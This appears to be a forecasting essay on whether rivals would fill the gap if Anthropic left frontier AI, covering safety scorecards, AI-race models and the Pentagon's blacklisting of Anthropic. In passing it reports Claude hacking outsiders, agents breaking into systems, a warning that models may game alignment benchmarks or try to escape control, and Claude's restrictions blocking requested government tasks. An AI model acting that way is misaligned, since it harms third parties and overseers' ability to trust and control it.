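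These reviews have their own limits. The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a companion study of how fast its research was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

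A review of one company is also little help in estimating a ratio between two. Anthropic has let METR publish unflattering conclusions about it, and a forecaster who compared those with a rival's silence would get k backwards. Exercises that cover several companies are more useful, such as the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

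### The argument over Anthropic's record

In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz reprinted Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's reply. Calvin began with Anthropic's growth: an in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. He also objected to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and to a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on the models Anthropic uses internally.

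Calvin's remaining complaints were about politics. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration more than the model's goals, and later backed away from the letter. After the White House reached agreements with AI developers, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place." It also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

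Amodei answered with choices that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill. Anthropic backed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and supported export controls on chips. It stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June, which Amodei thinks used up much of a several-month lead. He also cited his call for the government to have the power to block releases, Anthropic's February dispute with the Pentagon, and its long public risk reports.

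In response to Calvin's specific points, Amodei called the growth ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

Much of this exchange has little to do with k. Chips and computing deals make Anthropic larger, which affects total risk but not necessarily risk per unit. Lobbying for SB 53 affects every company in California, so losing it would affect how rivals behave after Anthropic exits. The biological filters, the Mythos delay and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies bear most directly on k, and all favour Anthropic. The filters are the strongest evidence, since customers can compare them with rivals' filters, and the customers they frustrate most would presumably choose a permissive successor. But Amodei chose the examples, and what Anthropic gave up is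 better evidence that it was sincere than that it reduced risk.

Calvin was also judging Anthropic by its own promises, whereas k compares it with its rivals. Mowshowitz holds that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." Someone who agrees can think both that Anthropic is dangerously careless and that k is well above 1.

### Averaging over the successors

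A lab usually has several successors, so k has to be an average. If developer i takes up a fraction wᵢ of the activity that others gain from the exit, and its risk per unit is kᵢ times the lab's, then

k = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. Each developer's weight depends on how much it gains from the exit, so a huge company that gains few of the lab's customers gets a small weight.

Suppose 90% of the activity goes to a near-equal with a risk ratio of 1.1, and 10% goes to a developer that is 20 times as dangerous per unit as the lab. Then

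k = 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 0.99 + 2.00 = 2.99

The typical customer has moved to a company that is barely worse, but the total risk from this activity has tripled, and the small developer accounts for two thirds of it. Even if that developer were only five times as dangerous, k would be 1.49, above the forecasting question's threshold of 1.25. A worse developer with a 10% weight contributes more than half of the risk whenever it is more than nine times as dangerous as the near-equal one.

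The earlier uncertainty about open-weight models therefore matters. Between 6% and 29% of a closed lab's customers might move to them. If the dangerous developer in the example publishes its weights, k is 2.2 if 6% move and 6.6 if 29% do.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, told the Harvard Gazette that a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. He thinks a closed model is very secure against consistent misuse when its developer combines the full set of protections, including filters and monitoring.

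The calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is a weak assumption for misuse. A terrorist can download an open-weight model whether or not Anthropic exists, and an accountant who switches to it from Claude does not make an attack more likely. The extra misuse risk caused by the exit could therefore be far smaller than 20 times the lab's. More use probably does increase the risk from agents that break into other systems while doing ordinary work. I would therefore use a high ratio for open-weight developers only when the main worry is accidents, or when the lab's customers would pay for the developer's next model.

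### From grades to a range for k

To turn FLI's scores into risk ratios, a forecaster has to assume how much danger a grade point represents. Let m be the factor by which risk rises when a company's score falls by one point. Then

kᵢ = m^(lab's score − developer i's score)

OpenAI's score is 0.38 points below Anthropic's, so if each point lower doubles the risk, OpenAI's risk ratio to Anthropic is 2^0.38, or 1.30. For illustration, the table assumes that 50% of Anthropic's activity goes to OpenAI, 30% to Google DeepMind, 15% to Z.ai (standing in for all open-weight developers), and 5% to xAI.

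| m | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | xAI | Weighted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 3.43 | 4.03 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 2.04 | 7.07 | 9.10 | 2.89 |

k passes 1.25 when m is about 1.32, so the successors count as worse if a full grade point means roughly a third more risk. At m = 3, Z.ai and xAI together take 20% of the activity and account for just over half of the risk. Averaging the successors' grades first and converting the result would give only 2.3 instead of 2.9, because it hides how bad the worst ones are.

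The SaferAI scores give a lower estimate. If risk is proportional to the percentage of criteria a company fails to meet, OpenAI's ratio is 67 ÷ 66, or 1.02. If Z.ai's missing policy counts as a score of zero, the same weights give a k of 1.16, which is below the threshold. The two scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI in the same order but can put k on opposite sides of the threshold.

Researchers can't estimate m reliably from the grades because they would need to know how often companies with different grades cause catastrophes, and no such catastrophes have happened. FLI's overall score also gives information sharing as much weight as existential safety, and includes measures such as watermarks and user privacy that have little to do with mass death. A company gets an F whether it narrowly failed or did nothing. Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model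 might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. The grades also don't account for capability, which was the main reason METR gave for thinking Anthropic's current risk was low.

The scorecards suggest values of k from about 1.2 to 2.9, but a forecaster's range should extend below 1, because Anthropic might be no safer than OpenAI and successors with weaker models could be less dangerous for a while. A median of 1.5 with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 2.8 seems reasonable to me. If the logarithm of k follows a bell curve, that implies about a 65% chance that k is at least 1.25 and a 20% chance that the successors are safer than Anthropic. The mean is about 1.7, higher than the median because there is a small chance that the successors are much more dangerous.

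These figures are based on rivals' present habits, used as a guide to 2028. Competition is probably fiercer than average in the futures where rivals fill the gap, so 65% may be slightly too low for P(successors worse, given filled).

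## How rivals' own caution would change

The estimate of k for Anthropic's successors assumed that they would keep their present habits. But they formed those habits while competing with Anthropic for customers and staff, and its exit could change them. Rivals might be more patient with one fewer competitor. They could also become less careful, because they would lose an example to copy and governments would hear from one fewer company asking for safety rules. If Anthropic said it was stopping because the work was too dangerous, the warning might alarm rivals and governments, or rivals might ignore it and pursue Anthropic's customers.

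Even a small change in rivals' caution could matter, because it would affect all of their work, not just the work they gain. A rival that did 10% more work but cut its risk per unit of work by 10% would pose about the same total risk as before.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

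Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

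The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, three teams each choose a safety level of 1/3, which gives a 67% chance of disaster. If one team leaves, the other two choose 1/2, and the chance falls to 50%. The benefit of one exit shrinks quickly as the field grows. With nine teams, the number of companies in the FLI index, one exit lowers the chance only from 88.9% to 87.5%.

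The race is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. In either case, going from three teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. But a team's exit can increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and cutting corners gains them little. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 3.1% with three teams to 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is more likely to win a smaller race.

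Armstrong and colleagues made all the teams alike, so their model has to be extended slightly to study what happens when the most careful one leaves. The extension again uses μ = e = 1 with no knowledge of capabilities, but one of the three teams fixes its own chance of disaster at 10% and has enough extra capability to win a third of the time despite its caution. The other two still choose a safety level of 1/3, so the overall chance of disaster is 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 67%, or 48%. If the careful team left and the others kept the same safety level, the chance would rise to 67%. But with only one opponent each, they would raise their safety level to 1/2, and the chance would be 50%. A forecaster who assumed fixed safety levels would therefore expect the exit to add 19 percentage points of risk instead of two.

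If the careful team's own chance of disaster were 20%, its exit would slightly reduce the total risk, from 51% to 50%, even though the team would be more than three times as safe as either rival.

The extension probably exaggerates how much rivals would relax their caution, because it has only three teams, one prize and maximum enmity, and it leaves out customers, regulators and reputations. But it shows that a value of k based on rivals' present conduct can be badly wrong for a world without the lab.

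### Rivals that adjust their speed

In newer models, labs choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all. A lab that goes faster therefore bears only part of the danger it adds, but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning. In an illustrative scenario with three labs, racing gets them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Each additional lab increases the others' incentive to race.

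If only one lab in Gan's model slows to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way to that pace. This counts against the idea that rivals would offset a careful lab's caution. But Gan warns that their response depends on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce the lab's restraint. Gan also chose the strength of competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real labs are under that much pressure.

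*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows with the distance between the leading firm's capabilities and what safety research can handle. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader has reason to pause until safety research or its rival catches up, but the trailing firm keeps racing.

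For two tied firms, keeping pace with safety research is worth more than racing forever if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits when both race

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed. If joint racing would raise profits by 10% a year and g is 0.4, the hazard has to be at least 6% a year. Even then, each firm may be tempted to race alone, especially if it can hide its progress.

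A reckless follower that takes the lead after another lab exits might become more cautious because it no longer has anyone to catch, but only if it also believes the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. An exit could shift those expectations toward either one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation can sometimes make things better. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. The pool stays fixed after an exit only if rivals take over the lab's chips and staff. If they do, the replacement that makes r high could also leave the remaining firms more room for safety.

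Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a small test of the argument that less competition makes rivals more careful. If OpenAI and Google used the weeks until January for longer safety tests, that would support the argument, whereas bringing forward their own training or releases would count against it.

### A race between pairs of volunteers

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams follow their incentives perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

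In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

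The researchers had predicted that a 90% maximum would make people more careful than a 60% maximum. The higher maximum made almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses, in which the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. With more detailed controls, the odds ratio was 1.9 for participants who had just chosen Safe themselves. The planned statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives a ratio of only 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

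The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one analysis (p = 0.048) and 27% in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The experiment can show that people sometimes match a rival's risks even when nobody forces them to, but not how strongly a company would. A company's decision passes through executives, lawyers and investors, and its mistakes can hurt people outside the race, whereas participants risked only their own winnings. Every participant had one rival throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a competitor leaves. A better test would use groups of three, remove the most careful player halfway through in some of them, and compare what the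 other two did next across groups.

If companies match one another's level of caution, then without a careful lab they might copy a reckless one, which would offset some of the benefit of having fewer companies in the race.

### Whether rivals copy a safer lab

Anthropic says its first Responsible Scaling Policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

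The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but there are other explanations. METR had been promoting the idea to developers in 2023, so several companies might have adopted it without Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Anthropic may have made it easier for governments to ask for that promise by showing that a company could operate under such a policy, but its example was hardly the only cause.

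Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes one way rivals might come to copy Anthropic's practices. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. One test of Amodei's account is whether companies that compete with Anthropic for staff adopt its practices sooner than companies that don't.

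In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside reviewers inside AI companies. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Again, the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI copied the idea or both companies were responding to that summer's incidents.

Companies copy weaker practices too. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI's requirements under that rule therefore depend more on its least careful rival than on its most careful one. A reckless company that replaced Anthropic could trigger the rule by releasing such a system, though Anthropic's exit alone would not.

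If Anthropic left, rivals could keep the practices they had already copied. Over the two years in question, they would mainly lose future examples to follow, along with some of the pressure to keep old promises. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which commits six companies to safety controls and audits, would still have five signatories. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so those five could also gradually stop following it.

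The opposing argument is that a safer lab speeds up the race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to also set a good example, which pushes others to compete on both. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company could set the same example from second place. The models support Mowshowitz's view of the effect of an extra competitor.

Direct evidence is harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models on the same day in February 2026, but this is weak evidence because a company can move a release date in days, while training takes months. The charge that Anthropic's progress makes rivals move faster would be weaker if their spending and training schedules followed the supply of chips and showed no response to that progress. The charge is most persuasive as an objection to founding the lab, since closing it now would not erase what its rivals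 have learned or the money they have raised.

Anthropic's influence on governments is just as hard to measure. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump rejected the idea, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A lab that stops training but stays open could still lobby, though perhaps with less authority, because a call for a slowdown is more credible from a leading company than from one that has stopped competing. If a legislature passed strict rules while the leading labs opposed them or stayed silent, Anthropic's advocacy would seem less important.

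### The dispute over stopping alone

One argument against a unilateral pause is that some companies close behind the frontier would welcome it, because they could raise money and hire staff more easily, and would see no reason to slow down. Rivals do go after customers quickly, as Anthropic did when OpenAI threatened to leave Cursor, but that doesn't prove they would also cut their safety work. The argument would be much weaker if the nearest rivals announced their own pauses after a serious pause.

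In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a newsletter post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) adds that companies need a lead and some market power to take costly precautions. If the leaders paused, he expects trailing companies to catch up and take more risks. But his premise also supports the opposite conclusion, that the remaining companies would be more careful, because a leader's exit would give them more market power. To decide between the two, a forecaster could check whether developers spend a larger share of their resources on safety when their lead grows.

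A second objection is that nobody would believe a lab that closed as a warning. There may be a long period when a lab can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince outsiders that they are dangerous. If it stopped then, it might look deluded and make later warnings less credible. People who want a leading lab to close reply that a closure would be far harder to dismiss than a statement, because the owners would be giving up an enormously valuable company. It would warn governments and show other labs that somebody was willing to stop.

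The events of autumn 2026 offer some evidence for each side. News of the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation spread well beyond the AI industry. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the journalist Jasmine Sun mentions musicians posting about Coxon, and the hosts discuss why the break-in had an effect that years of warnings about extinction did not. So the public can take an alarm seriously, at least after an incident. Governments have responded less. In November, the United States and China were still refusing to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

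A closure would be a stronger signal than a resignation, and harder to explain as self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that regulation would mainly protect the companies now asking for it, but a company that closed would have no profits to protect. People could still think the business was failing and using safety as an excuse, especially if it was losing money. If a profitable leading lab closed over safety and governments had passed no binding rules a year later, the argument that closure works as a signal would be much weaker.

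The writer Scott Alexander brought these arguments together in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever others do. Mowshowitz summarises and answers the essay in a post of 2 November. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a mutual pause, but he thinks it will probably fail. That leaves Plan C, his name for everything else, where the best hope is that safety-minded companies lead the race and use their lead well. If those companies stop and their most worried staff resign, Plan C is left to people who care less. In an exchange Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander gives a really good version of the plan a better than 90% chance of working.

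Mowshowitz agrees that Plan C suffers if everyone concerned follows SURA completely. But he thinks moderate versions probably help both plans, because people who quit and speak out raise awareness. He also rejects outright the excuse that someone else would do the evil thing anyway. He and Alexander are partly answering different questions, since one more resignation could help even if it would be a disaster for every careful person to leave.

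Alexander's case depends on safety-minded companies giving up their lead when safety requires it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is modest evidence that one of them would. If a leading lab released a model despite clear warnings from its own tests, that would be evidence against his case. Mowshowitz's case would be weaker if resignations continued while the public lost interest and the labs replaced the people who left with less worried ones.

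In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to openly trying to dominate the field, because every racer thinks it is one of the good guys. If foreign developers see it that way, a safety-focused lab's lead gives them a reason to hurry, and its exit might calm them. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his second choice, after a mutual pause, is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Buterin's concern would be weaker if Chinese developers kept the same pace whether American labs sped up or slowed down.

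*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a less drastic option than stopping for good, in which a lab pauses capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This would test the replacement claim while limiting what the lab gives up. But rivals who expect the lab to resume can wait, so their inaction would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent exit. Anthropic's current delay is an even weaker test, because it has a planned end date and does not depend on what others do.

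For the two-year question, a forecaster can multiply k by the factor by which rivals' risk per unit changes after the exit. In the simplest version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, that factor is 0.75 when three teams become two and 0.98 when nine become eight. Nobody has measured how much losing Anthropic as an example or a lobbyist would raise the factor. A median of 1 with an 80% interval from 0.75 to 1.3 seems reasonable, with somewhat lower values if Anthropic stopped with a public warning that rivals and governments had reason to believe.

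## Cases in which technology companies withdrew

When a company withdraws, customers, rivals and governments all respond at once, so forecasters can use past cases to test the replacement claim as a whole. For each case, they can ask whether anyone filled the gap, who did, how soon, and whether they did so on worse terms, meaning weaker limits on use than the departing company had insisted on. These limits are only a rough stand-in for the risk ratio k, but outsiders can sometimes read them.

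Four withdrawals by technology companies are well known. Google closed its Chinese search service in 2010 and left a military AI project in 2018, three companies decided in 2020 to restrict police use of facial recognition, and Anthropic broke with the Pentagon in 2026. Each case involved a single product or contract, and rivals could respond with products they already had.

### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

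Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, as Amodei (2026) noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Its contract was worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, Claude was still the only AI model used on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*.

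The Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to allow use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement. Defence officials replied that both categories have many grey areas and that the military can't negotiate individual cases with a private company. They threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the military.

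Amodei refused on 26 February but said that Anthropic would much prefer to keep serving the military. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and gave the Pentagon six months to switch.

The Pentagon expelled Anthropic for refusing a condition, so this was not a withdrawal in the ordinary sense. A customer that expels a supplier will work hard to replace it, and the Pentagon could also put pressure on other companies. Within days, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. If Anthropic had left against the Pentagon's wishes, the Pentagon might have tried to get it back instead.

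Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Defense Department contracts that allowed any lawful use, and that xAI that week became the second company approved for classified work. Sources told Axios that xAI's Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

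### OpenAI's terms

Earlier that day Sam Altman had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI listed three of its own in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

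The contract language OpenAI published is less reassuring, because its limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than the one Anthropic had demanded. It allows the military to use the models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen this limit. But Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where the law allowed such weapons.

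OpenAI relies on technical barriers to compensate for this difference. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor their use. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less so for a weapon that can receive instructions from a data centre.

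On surveillance, the original language barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's account of this protection "misleading at best". An important question was whether the military could analyse personal data it had bought legally. A source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic would have required the company to allow the analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

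On 2 March, three days after the first deal, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Altman admitted that he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI thus obtained in writing much of what the Pentagon had reportedly refused to give Anthropic.

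Words such as "deliberate" still allow surveillance that the military could describe as incidental. The Intercept (2026) also objected that the public has no proof that OpenAI's limits work. That is true, but outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's limits on a classified network either.

The Pentagon may have given OpenAI better terms because Anthropic's refusal had strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. The military was about to lose its main classified model, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a petition asking their companies to take the same stand as Anthropic. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's exit made its successor more careful. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have cared more about punishing Anthropic than about the terms, as a federal judge later concluded. In that case, other suppliers could have had the same protections by asking for them more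 quietly.

### Seven months to replace Claude

Signing a new supplier was much faster than switching to it. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

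On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy other companies' AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection in the morning release. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, so some reports count seven companies and others eight. Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not give dates or prices. Several mainly supply cloud services or chips, so not all eight are substitutes for Claude.

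The Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to DW. That phrase does not show whether Google, SpaceX or the others negotiated limits like OpenAI's. A forecaster should treat their terms as unknown rather than assume that they accepted everything Anthropic had refused.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would move by the end of the month. He added that everything on Maven, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he is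 not a neutral judge of its replacements.

Several people gave the BBC a different account, saying that in late September the military was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Palantir had built Claude into Maven. On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play."

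Replacement therefore took a few hours if measured to a signed deal, but about seven months if measured to a complete switch. Seven months is well within the two years allowed in the forecasting question about Anthropic, but too long to support a claim that rivals would replace a lab at once.

Claude also stayed in service throughout the transition. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the ban, and the military used Claude in that war. If Anthropic had cut off access on 27 February, the only other approved model would have been Grok, which had been cleared for classified work only that week. The Pentagon case shows how long it takes to replace a supplier that keeps working during the transition. A lab that left suddenly could leave a gap for months, though the government might not allow a sudden exit, since it had already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military.

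### Two rulings and continued use elsewhere

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she found the only justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic could still reach its models after deployment, which the government later conceded was untrue.

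The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why it does it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government has urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

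Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to resume using Claude. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier. Her decision matters more for other customers, because she blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

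Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Breaking Defense mentions reports in May that the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos despite the ban. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin noted officials were still discussing the use of Mythos in other sensitive work. On 3 December Anthropic and five other companies met with administration officials about the White House's AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The replacement share r may therefore be close to 1 for the Pentagon's work and much lower for Anthropic's government business as a whole.

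The contract's maximum value of $200 million was also just about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept its researchers and computing power and continued to train frontier models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had developed their own models before the dispute. The case is good evidence that rivals will quickly take a contract they can already serve, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would replace a lab's frontier research.

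### Project Maven after Google left

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find objects in drone footage with AI. Google was one of its first suppliers. According to leaked emails, Google's part was worth about $15 million over 18 months, and its sales staff hoped this would grow to $250 million a year. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen later resigned. On 1 June Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

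Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's work on Maven, so the replacement took at most nine months after Google's contract ended. The defence start-up Anduril also worked on Maven. In 2021 Forbes reported that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of Maven work after Google's exit. Google had given the Pentagon nine months' notice, which made the change easier.

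The later contracts were far larger. In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. At most part of this was business that Google gave up, because Maven had grown from a tool for analysing video into a general platform for military data. Much of that growth would probably have happened if Google had stayed, and some of the new work might have gone to Google.

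The companies that replaced Google on Maven probably accepted worse terms. Google had described its work as non-offensive, while Palantir openly seeks combat work. By 2026, Maven's users were feeding satellite and drone data into AI models to identify potential targets. But the details of the early contracts are not public, and Google might have loosened its own limits if it had stayed. In February 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2026 it joined the list of suppliers for classified networks.

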